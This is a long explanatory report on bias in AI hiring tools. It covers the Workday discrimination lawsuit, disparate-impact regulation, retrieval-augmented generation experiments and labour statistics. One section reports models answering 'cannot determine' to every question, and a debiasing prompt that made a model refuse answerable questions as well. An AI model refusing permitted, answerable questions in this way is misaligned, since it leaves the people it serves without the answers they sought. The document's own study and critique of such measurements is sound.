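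The main legal test of responsibility for such tools is a lawsuit against Workday, whose HR software more than 11,500 organisations use. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises the court record to December 2025. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in a California federal court in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. He says he was rejected at the screening stage for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, sometimes within an hour or outside business hours.

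In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. She let the disparate-impact claims continue because the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications. She ruled only that these allegations could support a case and did not decide whether they were true.

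In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report that on 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss the California-law claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law.

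More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to refuse those classes and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

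Workday argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, a rejection alone is weak evidence that the software was responsible. But most applications fail with or without AI, so similar reports about both groups of employers don't show that the features had no effect. Comparing selection rates by age would be a better test, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do this because the data contain no ages.

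### Who has to measure what?

US federal law still lets applicants sue over a hiring practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it, but federal agencies are withdrawing from enforcing this "disparate impact" rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the rule. In a 9 June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination.

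The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact discrimination cases in August 2026. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

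The EEOC may also stop collecting data on the sex, race and ethnicity of employees, which employers with at least 100 workers must report each year. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The data don't cover applicants, so they never showed whom a screening tool rejected. An applicant who sues will usually have to get that information from the employer or vendor, if either recorded it.

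New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific. It requires an employer that uses a covered automated tool to have an independent auditor test it every year and to publish a summary. The audit gives selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by the two combined, but not by age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that its worked example appears to merge all of the data. An audit that followed this example could report the invented vendor's combined ratios without revealing either of the two disparities.

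Employers also have considerable discretion in deciding whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect, according to research cited by Bommasani and colleagues. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

The EU's AI Act treats software for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. It puts most of the testing duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, but the Act doesn't prescribe a selection-rate ratio or any other single measure of bias. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them.

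The Act also requires human oversight, and providers must design their systems so that overseers can stay aware that they tend to rely too much on the output. Awareness may not be enough, because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased recommendations even when they thought they were poor quality.

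## Does giving a model retrieved documents make it more or less biased?

Removing candidates' names still leaves proxies for gender and race, and human reviewers tend to follow biased recommendations. An employer might therefore try to give the model better information with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds documents from a collection to the prompt. In experiments, RAG has made models more biased in some cases and less biased in others, depending mainly on what the documents contain and whether the question already has a clear answer.

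Almost all of these experiments use general bias benchmarks, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence, answers a short question about two people or says whether it agrees with a stereotype. None of the experiments involves screening job applicants, so any conclusion about hiring drawn from them is an inference.

### From the collection to the answer

Bias can enter a RAG system through the collection, the query, the retriever or the model's use of the retrieved documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured it at every point except the query. They asked 220 questions about who had made a notable contribution in an occupation, such as philosophy. Each question offered two possible answers, a man and a woman who both fitted the description. The collection contained the introductions of Wikipedia articles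 about historical figures. Their bias score is the share of women minus the share of men, from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women).

About 75% of the biographies in the collection described men (a score of −0.49). The retriever increased this imbalance, ranking a document about a man first 90% of the time. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B chose the man for about 54% of the questions. It chose him for 90% with one retrieved document and 83% with five. This shift is unsurprising, because the prompt told the model to answer from the context and neither answer was wrong.

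The same researchers also asked political questions, this time with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements in the collection. Retrieving one document reduced Llama's lean towards liberal answers from −0.72 to −0.30. Retrieval therefore made the same model more biased on one subject and less biased on another, and the most likely reason is how balanced the collection was.

Mentioning a person's identity in a query can introduce bias. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oliveira, Silva and Fontão, 2025) added 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age, one at a time, to 100 short texts. Three small models then labelled the sentiment of each text using four comments retrieved from about 140,000 posted online. In 28.5% of cases, adding a term changed how many of the four comments were toxic. It changed the sentiment label in 18% of cases for Mistral 7B,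 30% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33% for Nemotron 8B.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main source of these changes, but their experiment can't show that, because the models saw the added term as well as the comments and there was no run without retrieval. The researchers also didn't add neutral words for comparison. Since trivial changes also affect embedding searches of résumés, some of the 28.5% is probably ordinary instability. A hiring system that builds its query from the applicant's own text still faces this risk.

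### Less bias with ordinary text

The most favourable results come from Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*. They gave Llama 3 8B sentences with a missing word and two words to choose from, one of which fitted a stereotype. In one sentence, Julius has experience of rescuing either "men" or "women" in distress. The score for each sentence compares the probabilities that the model gives the two words:

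score = max(0, log *P*(stereotyped word) − log *P*(other word))

If the model gives the stereotyped word a probability of 30% and the other word 10%, the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the other word is more probable, the score is 0. For each sentence, the retriever supplied five passages of about 250 words, either from Wikipedia or from a sample of ordinary web pages. Parihar and Cheng repeated the test with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

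| Type of bias | No documents | Wikipedia | Web | Reasoning, no documents | Reasoning, Wikipedia | Reasoning, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.11 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.85 | 2.52 | 2.42 |
| Race | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 3.26 | 3.79 | 4.04 |
| Profession | 3.72 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 3.60 | 4.38 | 4.90 |
| Socioeconomic status | 2.07 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 2.60 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| Overall | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

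Without reasoning, both collections lowered the overall score by about 15%. Bias fell in nine of the ten categories and rose only for socioeconomic status. Web text did as well as Wikipedia, which Parihar and Cheng take as a sign that the variety and volume of the text matter more than its quality. But almost any extra text might have had this effect. Testing irrelevant passages would have settled the question, but they did not do so.

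The score can also fall when the model prefers the stereotype just as often as before, which could account for some of the improvement. Suppose the difference between the two log probabilities is +3 for one sentence and −3 for another. The average score is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If extra text makes the model less sure of both answers, so that the differences become +2 and −2, the average falls to 1, even though the model still prefers the stereotype in one of the two sentences.

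When the model reasoned before answering, retrieved documents raised the overall bias score instead of lowering it. Reasoning alone hardly changed the score, which went from 2.72 to 2.77, but adding documents raised it to 3.41 or 3.53. Parihar and Cheng suggest that spelling out a justification reinforces stereotypes. It may also make the model more confident in whichever word it picks, which this score would count as bias. The reversal matters because many current models reason before they answer.

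Retrieval also reduced bias in two tests that compare the tone of a model's longer answers about different groups. A second model, Mistral 7B, improved on those tests too. On the missing-word test, however, its overall bias score rose from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web text, and its gender bias score rose from 0.78 to 1.00 and 1.06. The favourable result on that test therefore comes from only one model, in a single run without margins of error.

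### More bias with stereotyped text

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, controlled the content of the documents. They collected 64,142 sentences, each expressing either a stereotype, such as that women can't drive, or its opposite, that men can't. Sixteen models then answered questions with ten of these sentences in the prompt.

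Many of the questions were unanswerable. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which one is the secretary. The right response is that it is impossible to tell. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype. The table gives the scores on unanswerable questions about gender for the post-trained versions of five models.

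| Model | No documents | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Opposites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −2.38 | 4.61 | −3.08 | −8.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

The stereotyped collection raised the gender bias score of all 16 models, including the largest and the one built for reasoning. The mixed collection raised it for eight and lowered it for the other eight. Retrieval therefore increased gender bias consistently only when the documents were stereotyped. The effect was much smaller, on average, when the question contained enough information to answer it. Similarly, applicants whose résumés plainly meet or fail the requirements may be less exposed to this bias than borderline applicants.

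Bias depends on more than the share of retrieved documents that contain stereotypes. In the mixed collection, a retriever that matches words returned a smaller share of stereotyped documents (46%) than one that compares embeddings (59%), yet GPT-3.5's bias score was 17.4 with the first and 9.8 with the second. Retrieving three documents was enough to raise bias sharply, but beyond five the scores levelled off or fell, perhaps because the extra documents were less relevant.

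These collections are far cruder than anything an employer would store, so they are more useful as a stress test than as a forecast of bias in real hiring. The nearest equivalent in hiring would be old interview notes, where a phrase such as "not assertive enough" might recur in the files of rejected women.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala also tried having GPT-3.5 first write a neutral summary of the stereotyped documents, which cut GPT-3.5's bias score from 14.5 to 6.4 and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 24.0 to 18.3. Prompting was less dependable, as it is in hiring tests. A two-step prompt that hid group labels and then told the model to ignore stereotypes lowered GPT-3.5's score to zero but raised Qwen 2.5 14B's from 4.6 to 16.8.

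### Does a larger model resist better?

A larger model might be better at recognising and discounting a prejudiced document. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. The table shows how often they agreed. Each range covers two retrievers, one that matches words and one that compares embeddings.

| Model | No documents | Web pages | Wikipedia |
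|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7–57.1% | 16.7–43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4–39.6% | 32.0–35.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2–25.0% | 15.4–16.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3–4.7% | 4.8–4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6–22.7% | 21.0–23.1% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 3.6–5.7% | 1.9–4.9% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0–0.1% | 0% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval often makes models of up to about 8 billion parameters less fair and larger ones fairer. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The two versions of Llama 3 are the best evidence, since they agreed equally often without documents and their rates of agreement changed in opposite directions when documents were added. But three small models are too few to establish a threshold, and one of them, Mistral 7B, barely changed. Qwen 2.5 72B, a large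 model, also became less fair when the document collection contained only stereotypes.

They also conclude that the choice of retriever matters little, but their own figures suggest that it matters for small models. Llama 3 8B agreed with 15.2% of the statements when the retriever matched words in web pages and 25.0% when it compared embeddings. The test counts only agreement with stereotypes, so it can't distinguish a prejudiced model from one that longer prompts have made more likely to agree with statements in general.

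One remedy was to have the model discard biased documents before answering, then restore any it needed, so the filter depended on the model's own judgement. This cut Llama 3 8B's agreement from 25.0% to 4.2%, slightly below its rate without retrieval, but raised Mistral 7B's from 39.6% to 42.6%.

### Models refuse less when they have documents

Even harmless documents can increase measured bias by making a model more likely to answer. This idea comes from *No Free Lunch* by Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), who tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two early Llama models. They varied the share of unfair documents in a collection from none to all. A 20% share was enough to produce biased responses, and fairness generally declined further as the share grew.

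When Hu and colleagues removed every unfair document, most types of bias were still worse than without retrieval. For the two GPT models, these included gender, age and socioeconomic status. With retrieval, the models said "I do not know" less often. Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents made them more confident, so they answered questions they would otherwise have declined.

One of their tests resembles candidate assessment. The models predicted whether American students had scored high or low in reading in 2009, based on details such as sex, race and parents' education. When the prompt included clean records of other students, all four models treated boys and girls less equally than without retrieval. But the records seem to contain the students' real scores, and girls did better than boys in reading that year. A model that learned this from the records could become more accurate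 and still move further from equal rates.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models refused less often when given documents. Without documents, Mistral 7B refused all 220 questions about men and women in various occupations; with one document, it refused 0.9%. Gemma 2 9B's refusals fell from 96.8% to 14.5%, and its bias score went from −0.03 to −0.67. A refusal counts as zero bias, so the near-zero score without documents is not evidence that Gemma was fair. The published rates imply that it answered only seven questions without a document and chose the man in all seven, though seven answers are too few to show how it would have answered the rest. With a document, it answered 188 and chose the man in 89% of them.

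In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B whether Wikipedia entries about a man and a woman were relevant to a topic. When neither was, the model correctly said so 52% of the time without retrieval and 22% with a simple RAG system. Its errors also became more lopsided in favour of women, with the gap growing from 0.06 to 0.17 on a scale where zero means an even split. When exactly one entry was relevant, the gaps between the sexes stayed below 0.04 with every method the researchers tried.

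In hiring, this effect probably matters most when a model can decline to choose, which it can't do if it must score every applicant. When a model compares two similar applicants, for example, retrieved documents might lead it to pick one instead of calling a tie.

### One model, opposite results

Several of these studies tested Llama 3 8B or its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B. These models are so similar that most of the disagreement between the studies must come from the documents and the tests. Higher scores mean more bias in every row except the last, where scores further from zero mean more bias.

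| Study | Documents | Task | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parihar and Cheng | Wikipedia or web | Fill in a word | 2.72 | 2.33 or 2.31 |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Web | Agree with a stereotype | 5.9% | 15.2% or 25.0% |
| Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala | Stereotypes | Answer the unanswerable | 5.65 | 14.68 |
| Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala | Opposites | Answer the unanswerable | 5.65 | 0.74 |
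| Zhao and colleagues | Biographies, mostly of men | Choose a man or a woman | −0.07 | −0.80 |

The content of the collection explains the last three rows but not the first two, where both studies used general web text. Those two studies differ in their tasks and measures. A query that states a stereotype outright will tend to find pages that discuss or repeat it, whereas a sentence about Julius rescuing people may find pages about rescue. A long prompt might also make a model less confident, which lowers the missing-word score, and more inclined to agree, which raises the agreement rate.

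A recruiter's query would usually be a job advertisement or a résumé, which is closer to the sentence about Julius than to a bare stereotype. This is a reason to be mildly optimistic about retrieving from ordinary job descriptions. Records of past candidates and the hiring decisions made about them are more like the skewed biographies. Karvonen and Marks found gaps with realistic prompts that did not appear with simple ones, so an employer would have to test the full prompt, including the retrieved documents, on real applications.

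The evidence is also old for this field. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, o4-mini, came out in April 2025. Many are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama suggest that stronger models may handle ordinary web text better, but results for o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B suggest that such models will still follow a slanted collection of documents.

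### Predicting bias from the documents and their order

If an employer knew how much each document influences the answer, it could choose documents that offset one another. Zhao and colleagues developed a formula for this:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *b*

*R* is the bias of the answers over a whole set of questions, on the scale from −1 to 1, and *k* is the number of documents in each prompt. *E*₁ is the average bias of the documents in first place, *E*₂ that of the documents in second place, and so on. Each weight *w* shows how strongly the model follows the documents in its place, and *b* is mostly the model's own bias. To estimate the weights, the researchers fixed the mix of male and female biographies in each place, ran all the questions, measured *R*, and repeated the process for many mixes.

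In an invented example, a system retrieves two documents, with *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 0.3 and *b* = −0.1. If 90% of the first documents and 80% of the second describe men, then *E*₁ = −0.8 and *E*₂ = −0.6. The predicted bias is 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × (−0.6) − 0.1 = −0.68, so the model would choose the man 84% of the time. Splitting the documents in both positions evenly between men and women would leave only the model's own bias of −0.1. To reach zero, the system could make 60% of the first documents about women (*E*₁ = 0.2) and split the second evenly, since 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.

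For gender with two documents, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in bias across mixes that the researchers had held back for testing. It explained less with five documents, and only 40% for Gemma, which refused about half of those questions when the retriever worked normally. The weights varied by model. Llama relied most on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave more weight to later ones on gender. An employer that changed models would therefore have to estimate the weights again.

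Zhao and colleagues then used the formula to rerank documents. For each question, their method takes the 20 most relevant documents and adjusts each one's relevance score according to its group and its possible place in the prompt. It tries 81 strengths of adjustment and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero. With two documents, this moved Llama's gender bias from −0.80 to 0.02. The selections lost a modest amount of relevance, scoring 0.89 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible selection) to 1 (the best).

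They tested four models on two subjects, gender and politics, with two, three or five documents, giving 24 combinations. The measured bias ended up within 0.1 of zero in 17 of them. The other seven included all three of Gemma's political tests and the five-document gender tests for three of the four models.

As in job recommendation, a model with an overall score of zero can still show occupational stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint does not guarantee fairness to individuals. The method also needs a group label for every document. An employer could label its notes on past candidates by gender, but a job description or a list of required skills belongs to neither group, so the method would have nothing to balance.

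## Can labour statistics correct a model's picture of who does which job?

Labour statistics can correct a model that describes the workforce wrongly, but there is little evidence that they make its advice fairer. The one experiment reported to have reduced bias with official figures barely used them. A tool whose advice matched the workforce would have to give different advice to people who differ only in gender or race.

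The US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and are based on a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They seem safer than web pages or old interview notes as a source because they measure who does each job and what it pays.

### How wrong is the model's picture?

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations, and compared these workers with the US workforce of 2023. The models often made everyone in an occupation the same gender, although most real occupations contain both men and women. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers.

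The models usually exaggerated the real majority, but in 16% of cases they reversed it, mostly by making women the majority in male-dominated jobs. Women are 23% of US chefs but were between 59% and 100% of the models' chefs. Gemini 2.5 made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in reality.

On average across occupations, the models together overstated the share of Hispanic workers by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, and understated the share of Black workers by 9 points and white workers by 31. Part of the shortfall for white workers comes from labelling, because the official figures count white Hispanic workers as both, while the models gave fewer than 1% of workers more than one label. But labelling can't explain why Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

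Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models for stories about people in 106 occupations. Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% or more of the stories, depending on the model. But when the researchers ranked the occupations from most male to most female in each model's stories, all ten rankings were closer to people's stereotypes than to the real workforce, though only slightly for some models. The stereotype ratings date from 2003. Gadhia and colleagues also found that OLMo 3's stories overrepresented women compared with 2025 figures, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

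Correcting these models would therefore often mean showing fewer women in engineering and professional kitchens. Supplying the figures might not be enough, since models may already have learned them. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them, but lean towards men when generating media in local languages.

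### Thirty-two examples and no figures

Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024) seem to have made the first direct attempt to reduce bias with labour data, in *Unboxing Occupational Bias*. They described people by ethnicity, religion and gender, and had models complete sentences such as "The white Jewish woman works as..." or choose an occupation from a list. They then included as many as 32 examples in the prompt and reported that bias fell by 65% on average. For Falcon, a freely downloadable model, the bias score fell from 1 without examples to 0.82 with five, 0.34 with ten and 0.13 with 32.

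Gorti and colleagues say their examples come from US labour data, but none of the examples they print contains a figure. In one prompt, they tell the model to avoid "stereotypical responses" such as "The white Christian woman works as a teacher" and to follow "unbiased responses" such as "The black woman works as a software engineer". Other examples are plain sentences such as "My neighbor works as a farmer". The researchers apparently used the labour data only to choose which stereotypes to list.

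The prompt is therefore a fairness instruction with sample answers, and such instructions have had mixed results in hiring tests. Some of the sample answers also go against the statistics. Only about 20% of US software developers are women, so a model that copied the software engineer example would match the real workforce less closely.

A proper test would compare the instruction alone, the instruction with real figures, and the instruction with the same figures shuffled among occupations. Any improvement could be attributed to the data only if the real figures worked better than the shuffled ones. Gorti and colleagues did not make this comparison, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

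The official figures couldn't have served as a standard for many of these prompts. The table that Gorti and colleagues cite covers sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity but not religion, so it has no entry for white Jewish women. Their paper also states that women make up 19.8% of the US workforce, but *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of 47.1% from the same official source.

### A score that rewards not answering

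The bias score does not use labour data either. In the multiple-choice test, the correct answer was always "cannot determine", so a model that chose occupations in exact proportion to the workforce would have been wrong every time.

The score comes from *BBQ* (2021), a benchmark that asks questions about two people, often without enough information to answer them:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × biased answers ÷ answers other than "unknown" − 1)

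Suppose a model gets 100 unanswerable questions and correctly answers "cannot determine" to 40. Of the other 60 answers, 45 fit a stereotype. The score is 0.6 × (2 × 45/60 − 1) = 0.3, and this score cannot exceed 1. The formula that Gorti and colleagues print divides by the 40 "cannot determine" answers instead of the other 60, so the same model would score 0.6 × (2 × 45/40 − 1) = 0.75. Scores from that formula can exceed 1, which may be how Llama 3.1 got 1.28.

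Other scores fit neither version of the formula. When given no examples, GPT-4o mini answered "cannot determine" 90% of the time, so its score could be at most 0.1 under the original formula and would be negative under the printed one, but the paper reports 0.93. The paper also treats Mixtral's score of 0.68 in one passage as a sign that the model resists stereotypes, and in another as a sign that it follows them.

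Even the headline figure is hard to reproduce. The published scores fall by about 80% on average when the number of examples rises from zero to 32, based on the seven models that started above zero. The average fall is 70% if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started and ended at zero, is included.

The statistical tests don't measure bias. Gorti and colleagues recorded a 1 when a model named an occupation and a 2 when it didn't, so their analysis of variance, which compares averages, could show only whether the examples changed how often a model named one. Their other test checks whether values follow a bell curve, which values limited to 1 and 2 can't do. The published averages and standard errors also imply only 22 responses for each model and prompt type, although the paper describes a sample of 2,500.

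Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero because it answered "cannot determine" to every multiple-choice question, which doesn't help someone looking for work. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on the *BBQ* questions in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*. They added a short phrase to the prompt, meant to make Mistral 7B use its existing information about bias. On unanswerable questions, the share of correct "unknown" answers rose from 36% to 90%. But on questions that did have an answer, accuracy fell from 77% to 17%, because the model mostly replied "unknown" to those as well.

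### Biased by one standard, fair by another

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, used labour statistics as a standard but didn't put them in the prompt. They gave models ambiguous sentences, such as one in which a secretary meets a construction worker "because he was asked to". The model had to identify "he" as the secretary or the construction worker, or answer "unknown".

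Ko and colleagues scored the answers on balance, refusal and statistical alignment. For balance, they subtracted the rate at which a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" from the rate when it was "she", then averaged the absolute values of these differences. For refusal, they counted the "unknown" answers. For statistical alignment, they measured how steeply the differences rose with the share of women in each occupation. If a model matched the workforce, the difference would rise from −1 for an all-male occupation to +1 for an all-female one, a slope of 2.

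| Model | Balance (ideal 0) | Refusal (ideal 100%) | Alignment (ideal 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.07 | 48.9% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.24 | 17.0% | −0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.1% | 2.10 |

GPT-4o mini was the least balanced of the 17 models tested, and its choices were the closest to the real workforce. Llama 2 7B Chat was the most balanced, but its choices were almost unrelated to the workforce. Qwen2 did poorly on all three measures because it tended to link "he" with jobs held mostly by women.

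To find out which standard people prefer, Ko and colleagues asked 58 participants to pick the least objectionable of three answers: a mostly female occupation, a mostly male one or "Not Sure". Participants chose "Not Sure" only about a quarter of the time, and their choices had a slope of 1.41. Ko and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer answers in line with the statistics.

The survey only weakly supports using that standard. People who shared the usual stereotypes would have answered much the same way, because stereotypes about which jobs are male or female largely match the workforce. A slope near 2 also doesn't mean that every occupation matches its figure, since errors in different occupations can cancel out. Ko and colleagues say they don't intend statistical alignment to justify inequality.

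### Identical people, different advice

Matching the workforce conflicts more sharply with treating individuals alike when a model gives advice. In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men with the same skills and interests consult a careers tool. Dental assisting would suit all of them, and 90% of dental assistants are women. The table shows four rules the tool might follow.

| Rule | Women told about the job | Men told about the job | Women's share of those told |
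|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender and tell half of them | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Match today's workforce | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Favour the under-represented sex | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Tell everyone the job would suit | 100 | 100 | 50% |

To match the workforce, the tool has to make a woman nine times as likely to hear about the job as an identical man. More generally, if women are a share *s* of the occupation and a share *w* of the people advised, a woman's chance of hearing about it divided by an identical man's must be:

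[*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*w*/(1 − *w*)]

Here the ratio is (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.5/0.5) = 9. It equals 1, meaning equal treatment, only when *s* equals *w*, so the tool could match the workforce and treat these people alike only if 90% of its users were women.

Men and women may differ in the jobs they want. If more women than men say they want to work in a dental practice, a tool that ignores gender will still recommend the job to more women. That is a good reason not to demand that women receive 50% of the recommendations, but it doesn't justify aiming for 90%. If matching people's stated interests gave women a 70% share, reaching 90% would mean withholding the suggestion from men who had asked for that kind of work.

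Matching recommendations to the current workforce also tends to preserve its makeup. If people follow the advice, 90% of new dental assistants will be women, and the advice will seem right when checked against next year's statistics.

A tool might instead try to widen people's options. One could defend Gemini's many female engineers on these grounds, and van der Linden and colleagues accept that women's overrepresentation in high-status jobs could be seen as aspirational. But favouring the under-represented sex breaks equal treatment too. In the example, doing so leaves 70 women unaware of a job that would suit them. Telling everyone about every suitable job avoids this, but makes the lists longer and less selective.

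Equal treatment is the easiest of these standards to defend when a tool advises individuals. The tool can still widen their options by adding less obvious jobs to everyone's list.

### Where the figures help

Official statistics are the right standard when the question is about the workforce. A man who asks whether other men work in nursing should get the actual share of nurses who are men. The same standard applies when a company uses a model to invent a realistic set of workers, because a set in which every housekeeper is Hispanic is inaccurate.

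In job recommendation, the most promising use of labour statistics is to supply pay data, provided that everyone's prompt contains the same wage for a given occupation and region. This might narrow the gap between the salary targets that models suggest to men and women. Nobody seems to have tested it, but it would be easy to check by repeating Born and colleagues' salary questions with the same wage table in every prompt.

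Giving a model wages broken down by sex could add bias. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, American men typically earned $7,592 more than women. Three of the four models typically gave identical salaries to the men and women they invented in the same occupation. Telling those models to follow the figures for each sex would have introduced a pay gap. The figures can still help a woman find out whether she is underpaid, as long as the model doesn't treat the women's average as the salary she should aim for.

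The statistics also have gaps that a model might fill with guesses. The official list has no entry for sheriffs, and "supervisor" could refer to many of its entries, so *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) used substitutes for both. The bureau doesn't publish the share of florists who are women. Van der Linden and colleagues found no figures for combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, so the tables can't show whether a model misjudges how common Black men are in a job, even though some screening audits found a penalty for Black men.

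Even a complete table would describe groups, not the person asking. It is also easy to confuse the share of a job's workers who are women with the share of working women who have that job. Suppose that a region has 470,000 working women, and that 1,800 of its 2,000 dental assistants are women. Women hold 90% of these jobs, but only 0.4% of working women have one. Gorti and colleagues may have made this mistake, since they describe comparing the share of women to whom a model gave an occupation with the share of that occupation's workers who are women.

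Neither percentage shows who is suited to the work. A man considering dental assisting needs to know what the work involves and which of the required skills he already has. He cannot learn either from a count of current dental assistants by sex.

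## Do occupational databases and taxonomies make matching fairer?

Occupational taxonomies make matching easier to trace and may make it more accurate, but there is little evidence that they make it fairer by gender or race. Unlike labour statistics, they describe the work and the skills it requires, not who does the job now, so a system that compared people with jobs using only taxonomy entries would not need names. But most real systems also use other text, and even a list of skills can reveal something about the person.

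### What ESCO and O*NET contain

The European Commission maintains ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations). It lists 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages, according to *A Two-Stage Multilingual Job Title Matching System* (Rodriguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2025). *Grading the Unannotated* (2026), a paper on extracting skills from text, still cites version 1.2.0, from May 2024.

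Every ESCO occupation belongs to exactly one group in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which has four levels. For example, group 3 covers technicians and associate professionals, 32 covers those in health, 322 those in nursing and midwifery, and 3221 those in nursing alone. ESCO's occupations sit below the fourth level. ESCO marks each occupation's skills as essential or optional. It also lists alternative names, so software can treat "cabin crew instructor" and "flight attendant trainer" as the same job.

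The National Center for O\*NET Development runs O\*NET for the US Department of Labor. O\*NET is coarser than ESCO, with roughly 1,000 occupations grouped by sector. Its "detailed work activities" are specific enough to resemble the requirements in a job advertisement.

### One job seeker, from résumé to explanation

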